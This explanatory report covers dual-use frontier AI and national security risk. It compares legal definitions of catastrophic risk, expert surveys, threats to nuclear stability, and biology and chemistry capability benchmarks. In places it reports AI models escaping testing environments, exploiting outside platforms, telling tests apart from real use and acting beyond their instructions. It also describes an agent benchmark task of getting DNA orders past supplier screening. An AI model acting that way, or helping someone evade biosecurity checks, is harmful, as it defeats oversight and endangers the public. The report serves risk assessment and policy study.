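# Dual-use AI, rapid capability gains and the risk of a national security catastrophe

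## What dual-use AI and catastrophic risk mean

Dual-use artificial intelligence is AI that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps engineers fix them and criminals exploit them. The national security concern centres on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and on catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths or very large economic loss. Since 2023, the US government, the European Union, California and the leading AI companies have all specified which AI capabilities they think need special rules. They use similar terms but define them differently, so a claim that a model poses "catastrophic risk" is hard to judge without knowing whose definition applies.

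### Frontier models

A frontier model acquires its skills through training; engineers do not write them in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that developers build a network of simple processing units and train it on very large amounts of text, images or other data. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units. These strengths, called "weights", are numbers, and a file of them is in effect the model. Developers then refine the model for particular uses, and can also have it use more computing power on each answer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

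"Highest capability available" is an awkward legal standard because a company needs to know before training whether a rule will apply, and nobody can measure the skills of a model that does not exist yet. Lawmakers therefore use the amount of computation in training instead. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of Senate Bill 53, California's frontier AI law, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A computing cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would take a little under twelve days to reach that threshold at full theoretical speed.

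The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class at a tenth of that figure, 10²⁵. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code warned that this threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, though they had written the code with 5 to 15 companies in mind. California's law is narrower because its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that it covers about five to eight companies. A compute threshold is a proxy for capability and becomes outdated, which is presumably why SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

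### How AI differs from older dual-use goods

Dual use is an old problem. Industrial ammonia went into both fertiliser and munitions. Wildlife film crews and soldiers both use night-vision tubes, and US officials license their export partly on a "figure of merit" calculated from the tube's measured performance. That kind of control works because the tube does one job, an inspector can measure how well it does it, and each additional tube has to be manufactured. None of these conditions holds for a general-purpose AI model.

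EU law defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, and the useful tasks are closely related to the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems that write working code also help people create malware. Removing a harmful skill while keeping a related useful one is possible in principle, but according to the EU code, it takes more technical effort than blunter methods, as when reducing biosecurity risk without damaging biomedical research.

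Copying a model is also cheap. Training one may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who holds the weights can duplicate the file. Capabilities can also be copied without the weights. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee about "distillation", in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so he speaks for companies with a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but his technical point still holds.

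The least familiar difference is that AI developers learn what they have built by testing it afterwards, whereas an export inspector can establish what a night-vision tube does before it ships. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces a passage of the EU's AI Act acknowledging that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

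### Routes from a capability to national harm

The same skill can lead to disaster by quite different paths, and evidence about one path may say very little about another.

**Misuse by individuals or groups** is a concern because a model could supply expertise they lack. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Such help is already visible in computer crime. Meserole told the subcommittee that relatively unsophisticated criminals were making money by developing and selling AI-generated ransomware. Biological weapons could kill far more people than ransomware, but there is much less real-world evidence of AI helping people make them.

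**Use by states.** A government with weapons laboratories and trained hackers needs less instruction from AI, but it probably gains speed and scale. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in operations that ran from initial reconnaissance to data theft. Small water utilities and local governments may suffer most, because skilled attackers once thought them not worth the effort and automation reduces that effort. Trials that give novices a chatbot cannot measure how much AI helps states, whose operatives are already skilled.

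An AI system may take **harmful action that nobody ordered**, such as pursuing a task by means its operator never approved or evading the people trying to stop it. The extreme version is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Drawing on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. Since then, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the California governor's office, has cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. These incidents do not amount to permanent loss of control, but they give investigators real cases of unordered harmful action to study.

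A real event can involve both human misuse and misbehavior by the AI system itself. A criminal may direct an agent to attack one company, and the agent may go on to attack others without being told to. Asking who intended what is still useful, because a safeguard that blocks malicious requests does nothing against a system that misbehaves during an innocent one.

### Four definitions of catastrophe

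The 2023 US executive order, California's statute, the EU code and the companies' own frameworks cover many of the same risks, but only California's definition includes a numerical threshold for harm.

| Text | What it treats as dangerous | Size of harm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | A "dual-use foundation model": one with high performance at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety | No figure | Not in force since 20 January 2025 |
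| California SB 53 (2025) | "Catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes materially to severe harm by one of three listed routes | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter (2025) | "Systemic risk": a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale | No figure | Published and voluntary; the AI Act's underlying duties are binding |
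| A large developer's own framework under SB 53 | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, judged by thresholds the company writes | The company sets its thresholds; the statute's definition of catastrophic risk still applies | California requires the company to publish and follow it |

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave three examples of a serious risk: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model met the order's definition of dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards, or if it lacked a dangerous capability but could easily be modified to have one. The order did not specify a death toll, but this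 was less important because its main purpose was to obtain information from developers, including safety test results and the measures protecting model weights. In the interim, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, created a category of "covered frontier models". It widens voluntary national security oversight but does not require licensing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

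SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its human threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so it is lower than the "more than fifty deaths" in Brookings's summary, and a single airliner crash can exceed it. But the harm must come from a single incident, which excludes a billion dollars lost in a million small frauds.

The three routes in the statute are narrow: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of its developer or user. On a plain reading, a human hacker who closely directs a model through an attack that causes two billion dollars in damage fits none of them, though this would count as a danger under both the 2023 order and the EU code. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government,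 so much of the state route falls outside California's definition, at least when the state is the United States.

In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The AI Act bases "systemic risk" on that definition without setting a level for either. The code names four such risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. All but the last also appear in the American texts. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" to mean the side effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs, so the term's meaning needs checking in each source. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the code to 10 July 2025. Signing it is one way for a company to meet duties that apply whether or not it signs.

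Companies therefore do much of the line-drawing themselves. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and comply with them, but lets each company decide where to set them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this arrangement, arguing that the companies hold much of the technical expertise and that disclosure will produce evidence for better rules later. In November 2026, California's own advisers recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, but these proposals have not become law.

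### Benchmarks, uplift, thresholds and open weights

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. When nearly every model gets full marks, the benchmark can no longer separate good models from better ones, which is called saturation. Meserole noted that many public cybersecurity benchmarks were close to saturation by June 2026. A high score is also weak evidence of how a model will perform in conditions the benchmark doesn't test, just as a perfect score on a driving theory exam is weak evidence of how someone drives on ice.

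*Uplift* is how much further or faster a person gets with an AI model than with other available means. It depends on the person and on what the model is compared with. A satnav, for example, gives a stranger to the city a lot of uplift over a paper map but gives a local taxi driver hardly any. SB 53 puts a rough version of this idea into law. It disregards information from a model if substantially the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. Without that exclusion, developers could excuse a new model's output by showing that an earlier model already provided the same information.

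A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said stronger safeguards are needed. Thresholds are useful because developers and governments choose them before a model reaches them. The EU code also asks companies to estimate when they expect a model to pass the next threshold.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Open release has benefits, particularly for researchers and firms with little money. It also makes safeguards easier to remove, and the developer cannot see how others use the model. A mistaken release is permanent because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

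### An order for judging claims

The claim that a new model threatens national security combines several judgements. The first is which capability is at issue, since "powerful AI" is too broad to test; expert rankings help to choose. The second is what the evidence shows about that capability. This evidence comes from benchmarks, trials with people and real incidents, each of which can mislead in a different way. It makes sense to measure how fast the capability is growing and how soon it will spread to open-weight models only after these two steps, because rapid progress on a test of the wrong skill does not indicate danger. An estimate of risk draws on all of these judgements, as well as on who would want to do harm and what would stand in their way.

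Preparation is the last step in the reasoning, but it often has to begin before the earlier steps are finished. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Some measures are worth taking either way. An incident-reporting system, for instance, costs little and would supply the missing evidence if the danger proves serious.

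## Choosing which capabilities to watch

No government or company can test a frontier model for every possible danger, so each has to choose a short list, usually starting from expert surveys. Respondents generally rank AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks near the top, but the probabilities they give for catastrophe are opinions that depend heavily on who answered and how the survey defined catastrophe.

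### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) ranked 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

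Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm that is harder to measure, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and again assuming that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

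| Risk | Experts in the area | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
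| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities had the highest figure, but it was just half a percentage point above weapons and cyberattacks, and the intervals overlapped almost completely. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to name their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%.

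Converting the five-year chance of 21.5% to a yearly one makes it easier to compare with other risks. If the yearly chance *p* stays constant, the chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)⁵. Setting that equal to 0.785 gives *p* = 1 − 0.785^(1/5), or about 4.7% a year. The ends of the interval convert to about 3.6% and 5.9%. Assuming a constant rate simplifies the calculation, but the later years probably carry more of the risk if models keep getting more capable and safeguards don't improve.

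### Why 21.5% is not a measured frequency

The 21.5% is an average of personal beliefs. An insurer can say that 4.7% of the houses on a flood plain flood each year because it has counted them, but nobody has a comparable count of AI catastrophes. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the panel had said 1% and the other half 42%, the mean would be 21.5% even though nobody held that view. Saeri and colleagues did find sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record. The 95% interval indicates how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not whether those experts are right.

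The survey's estimates may be too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and these volunteers rated their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. However, one tournament defined a catastrophe as requiring around 800 million deaths, so differing definitions may explain much of the gap between these figures and the survey's.

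The definition matters in the Delphi study as well. An event that kills nobody can count as a catastrophe if it does enough financial damage, so the 21.5% is not the chance that AI kills a million people. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

The categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers events in which a person deliberately uses AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from the AI's own abilities, whether through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly fits both. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, is mainly a cause of other disasters. Adding the percentages would therefore count some catastrophes twice. Treating the risks as independent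 would also be misleading. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues point out that catastrophes are likely to be correlated, and they did not estimate the combined chance.

The panel gave a single rating to "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development and self-proliferation. This is the greater difficulty for someone choosing what to test, because they cannot tell from the study which of these capabilities worried the panel most.

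### How other rankings compare

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues group risks into malicious use, malfunctions and the side effects of widespread adoption, without ranking them by probability. They pay close attention to the quality of the evidence, which they consider robust for harm from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, though it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. In biology and chemistry, models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how far material barriers still stop people. The case for loss of control rests more on models' growing ability to work autonomously and to recognise when they are being tested. Ranking by strength of evidence would put cyber first, whereas the Delphi panel rated it jointly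 with weapons that could kill far more people.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) produced a similar list by surveying 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Asked for the top three threats from AI, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Cyber weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually ceding decisions to AI were each included by 39%. The survey recruited through professional networks, so its sample may overrepresent people already interested in AI risk, and it reflects only American views.

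The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives priority to crime and misuse, unreliable information, and failures in critical systems because these already cause considerable harm. The report, written by a largely Chinese group with a co-leader from Cambridge, puts loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities in a separate catastrophic category. It describes the conditions that could trigger such events as insufficiently understood and recommends assessing them in advance.

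Company frameworks are narrower. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites policies from Anthropic and OpenAI on the possibility of "large-scale devastation" through cyber weapons or biological agents. The EU code's four named risks are somewhat broader, but they do not include power centralisation, which the Delphi panel rated almost as severe as weapons. One likely reason for this omission is that a company can test whether its model finds software flaws, but no test of a model can show whether its owner will become too powerful. A company's list may therefore leave out a capability only because it is hard to test.

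### Four criteria

Expert lists of capabilities to watch are more useful when they include the reasons for their choices. Four criteria explain much of the agreement among experts, and they also help assess capabilities that no survey has covered.

*Scale of harm* is how much damage one event could plausibly do. A capability that could kill a million people deserves attention at a much lower probability than one that could shut down a company.

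*Whether a lack of skill is holding attackers back* matters because an AI model mainly supplies knowledge and skill. It adds most danger where attackers have the motive and the materials but don't know how to proceed. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but that AI agents, which can carry out some of the tasks themselves, may lower the practical barriers too.

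Whether defence can catch up depends on how quickly defenders can use the same technology. A software company can sometimes send a fix to millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine takes longer because it must go through trials and be manufactured.

*Whether the harm can be undone* affects when to act. The World Internet Conference contributors recommend fast response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities and set thresholds before deployment.

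The table applies these criteria to six kinds of capability. Its entries are judgements, and later evidence could change several of them, particularly in the skill column.

| Capability | Scale of one event | Is skill the main barrier? | Can defence catch up? | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Potentially worldwide, because disease spreads | Partly; experts disagree about production | Slowly | No |
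| Chemical weapons | Usually local | Partly; materials and delivery also matter | Better than in biology, because the harm does not reproduce | Not the deaths, but responders can contain it |
| Nuclear weapons | Extremely large | Not for building one, where material is scarce | Barely, once missiles are in flight | No |
| Cyberattack | From one company to national infrastructure | Often | Yes, but unevenly | Often, at a cost |
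| Autonomous action by AI | Unknown | No human attacker is necessary | Depends on how people build and monitor the system | Only while people can still stop it |
| Sudden military advantage | The balance of power between states | Partly; research speed and adoption also matter | Slowly, because weapons programmes take decades | Rarely |

Biology ranks high because it does badly on three of the criteria, though the importance of skill is still disputed. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 64% of those who answered the specialist questions were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the dual-use problem in biology, against 41% for chemistry. Many of them thought the main obstacle was still producing and spreading a pathogen, not designing one. Others warned against assuming that today's limits will last. Asked about biological and chemical weapons together, 52% expected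 AI to favour attackers and 12% expected it to favour defenders. Only 25 people answered this part, so those percentages represent about 13 people and 3 people respectively. Laboratory trials can test the importance of skill more directly than opinion surveys can.

The question of defence is hardest to settle for cyberattacks. Of the 42 respondents who answered the cyber questions, 88% expected AI to improve defence significantly or transform it, yet 57% expected the overall balance to shift towards attackers. Both can be true if attackers benefit sooner. A large bank may repair a weakness the day it learns of it, while a rural power company with one overworked administrator may take months. Cyber capability belongs on the list because misuse is already common and a lack of skill often holds attackers back. Victims can usually recover from an attack, but if one disables many essential services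 at once, people may die before engineers restore those services.

For autonomous action, the important questions are whether operators would notice it and whether they could regain control. The criterion about skill makes little sense here, since the danger may begin without any human attacker. None of the respondents to the cyber questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope, and 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built. On the broader question of AI operating outside human control within ten years, the median estimate was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. These answers vary too widely to give a settled estimate, which is a good reason to test for the component skills.

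### Military advantage between states

Mitre based his testimony on a February 2025 RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. The testimony concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at or above human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. He named five problems: sudden "wonder weapons", gradual shifts in national power, nonexperts gaining the ability to make dangerous weapons, AI systems acting as independent players, and instability as countries race to build AGI.

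Mitre's example of a *wonder weapon* is a cyber capability so effective that a country could disable its enemy's ability to retaliate in kind. He asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. A government with sole access to such a model might briefly have a decisive advantage, and its rivals would have little time to respond.

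*A gradual shift in power* may be more likely and would be harder to detect with benchmarks. Mitre cites the history of military innovation as evidence that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. OpenAI argues in a paper on frontier AI and security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If so, anyone watching for this danger should track how quickly armed forces put AI into ordinary use, as well as which country has the highest-scoring model.

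Instability could arise even if AI falls short of expectations, because a government that believes its rival is months from a decisive advantage may build up its forces or attack first. In the survey of practitioners, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce the risk.

Generous, Cook and Pruet, writing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that defence planners might struggle to keep up because AI is speeding up science while procurement stays slow. Planning depends on weapon systems being built at roughly the pace at which science makes them obsolete. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, for example, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century.

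They support this with three civilian examples. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. These impressive results come from fields with plentiful data or well-understood physics, and turning a predicted material into working armour takes much more work. The examples are therefore stronger evidence of faster discovery than of faster weapons development.

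Generous and colleagues argue that a team of six specialists might spend a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea on a hard mathematical problem, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all of those ideas may be worthless, but that hardly matters if checking them is cheap. Generous and colleagues expect this approach to suit military problems whose answers are easy to verify, such as finding better ways to detect undersea vehicles. It would help much less where testing each idea requires a flight trial or a new factory.

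### Nuclear stability

Nuclear deterrence works when each side believes an attack would bring unacceptable retaliation. Generous and colleagues describe four ways AI could undermine it. A breakthrough might prevent the United States from responding to an attack. An attacker might hide its identity, for instance with a cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon, and so expect no punishment. AI might turn a small crisis into a war before leaders understand what is happening. An AI system outside human control might not respond to threats at all.

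Disabling an enemy's ability to retaliate is the most dramatic possibility, but an attacker would need to find and destroy almost every submarine, missile and aircraft, since a few surviving warheads could still destroy the attacker's cities. It would also need to be very confident that the plan would work the first time. Generous and colleagues themselves think the United States could probably preserve its ability to retaliate by continually developing a wider range of weapons, though they acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

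AI could contribute to a mistaken nuclear launch without any such breakthrough. Even if a person makes the launch decision, armed forces could use AI to interpret warning data or advise commanders. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 42 people answered the nuclear questions, and 62% of them put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three concerns. The same share chose automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, under time pressure. Half thought the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits.

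Across the full sample, 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from launch and detonation decisions, but left out a proposal to ban it from nuclear targeting. Keeping launch decisions with humans is sensible, but it does not remove the danger of a false alarm, because a president with ten minutes to decide may rely on the same faulty warning that would have misled an automated system.

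### Why public evidence on state dangers is thin

In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. They did not find this very reassuring, because any country that made one would try to keep it secret. They are right about the incentive, but a lack of news is not evidence of a breakthrough either, since outsiders would hear nothing whether a military programme had succeeded, failed or never begun.

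Researchers cannot run a controlled trial of nuclear deterrence, and much public work leaves out military uses, in the case of the World Internet Conference contributors deliberately. The remaining evidence is mostly historical comparison and expert judgement, often from people with a stake in the answer. Generous and colleagues, for example, recommend a large new computing facility for the US national laboratories, one of which employed them. Their reasoning may still be sound. They argue that nobody can know what thousands of AI agents could discover about weapons until someone tries.

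Outsiders can look to civilian science for indirect evidence of undisclosed military progress. If AI starts solving long-standing research problems whose answers are easy to check, it is reasonable to suspect that governments are applying the same method to military problems of that kind. Civilian success would not prove that governments had found anything, but it would be a reason to revise estimates before any of them disclosed a result.

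## Reading tests of models in biology and chemistry

Companies, governments and non-profits test AI models to estimate how much they could add to an attacker's skills in biology and chemistry. In these tests, models have to answer exam questions, troubleshoot failed experiments, complete multi-step computer tasks and use specialised design software. Leading models now outscore most of the human experts who have taken these tests. The main dispute is over how closely the tests resemble the work of making a weapon.

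### Knowledge questions

The simplest tests resemble exams. One widely used multiple-choice test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Human experts scored 60% and OpenAI's o1 model scored about 87%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

A high score shows that a model can answer questions about the subject, but textbooks also contain this information. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI, and thought that many of the questions resembled those in a science quiz. They also had doubts about part of LAB-Bench, a set of research questions. In that part, models look for errors that the question writers inserted into published laboratory instructions, but anyone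 following the instructions in real life could read the correct version.

Knowledge tests are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A model that scores low on a virology test is unlikely to help anyone much, as long as the score reflects ignorance and not a refusal to answer.

Many of the older tests are also saturated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, studied this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple version of the method, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Suppose one model's ability matches a question's difficulty and another model is one unit stronger. Their chances are 50% and 73%, so a few dozen such questions would tell them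 apart. If the questions were four units easier, the chances would be 98.2% and 99.3%, and testers would need hundreds of them.

Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer distinguished between models, but some difficult ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in these difficult tasks, which are also thought to be the ones relevant to real-world risks. Flat scores on an old test are therefore not evidence that progress has stopped.

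The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers models released up to October 2025 and uses harder questions that the Institute keeps private. Its biology and chemistry sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs in relevant fields scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model's score was 60% higher than theirs in relative terms, or about 61%.

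### The Virology Capabilities Test

Much of the difficulty in laboratory work is finding out why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, covers this kind of problem. SecureBio, a US non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, developed it with the Center for AI Safety.

For SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Each question sets out an experimental problem, and the person or model answering has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions in a double-blind process. SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, along with a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. The final set has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

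To establish a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas in which they said they were most expert. They averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access, partly because the marking is strict. In the multiple-response version, an answer earns credit only if it includes every correct statement. A question with five statements would have 31 possible selections, so guessing would rarely work. The answer key also records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected.

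OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test, so it got more than half of it wrong. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. Given a written description and perhaps a photograph, o3 was more likely than nearly all of these specialists to pick the explanation that specialists collectively accept. This does not mean that o3 could do their jobs, which also involve planning projects, handling samples and noticing problems that nobody has described to them.

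Outperforming a lone specialist may be less impressive than it sounds, because researchers usually ask several colleagues when an experiment fails. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists. If so, models would help someone working alone much more than a member of a large laboratory.

SecureBio also ran the test on older models and found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, outscored the median virologist, a capability that had gone unmeasured for more than a year.

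The UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern with its own questions. Its experts scored 44% on troubleshooting in biology, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, at about 83%. In mid-2025, models also outperformed experts for the first time on questions that combined text with the kind of photographs a novice might take in a laboratory. Other AI models grade the open-ended answers, and the Institute says checking this grading is still a significant part of its work.

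The Institute also gave models long tasks that required them to write complete laboratory instructions. It graded the results from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that something essential was missing. Models first produced feasible instructions in late 2024. Laboratory work confirmed that some of these could be carried out, which is stronger evidence than a quiz score, although the Institute checked only a selection.

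### Scores in 2026

SecureBio now publishes its scores on a public dashboard that covers models from nine companies over more than three years. It runs every model with the same settings, which makes the scores easier to compare than those in developers' own reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three developers' reports all included a version of the virology test but gave different details about it.

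The table shows results from SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI models before their release.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% | About 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Practical methods used in most molecular biology laboratories | 56.2% | About 60% |
| World-Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 68% |

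SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the newer model beat every human expert on all of its knowledge tests. It also reports a gain of about nine percentage points over GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio. That implies a score of 59% for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio measured 53.2% in April. A different version of the model or different software around it may explain the discrepancy. A gap of five or six points between two models is weak evidence of a difference in capability unless they were tested under the same conditions.

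The best score on the virology test rose by about ten points between April 2025 and June 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Comparisons with individual experts can no longer show such gains, because the top model already outscores all of them. The answer key may also come to limit what the test can measure. SecureBio has found a few questions on which models consistently give a different answer from the experts, and it is not obvious which answer is right.

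Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology test but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, though those may have been easier. Counting refusals as zero better reflects what an ordinary user would get, while excluding them better reflects what the model knows. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines several tests. Some newer models score lower on it than older ones from the same company because they refuse more, but the overall trend is upward.

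SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the answer, so a refusal does not always mean that the model withheld the information. In a separate test of safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

### Tasks done by AI agents

Question-and-answer tests cannot show whether a model can complete a piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested eight models as agents that could write and run code, use biology software and, on two of the three tasks, search the web. The tasks were to design DNA fragments that fit together, to get a DNA order past the checks that suppliers run for dangerous sequences, and to program a liquid-handling laboratory robot. Each task stands for one step on a possible route to obtaining a hazardous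 sequence. Software marked the results against fixed criteria and gave partial credit.

The human comparison group had PhDs in biology or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours and earned $200 for each task, and were not allowed to use AI.

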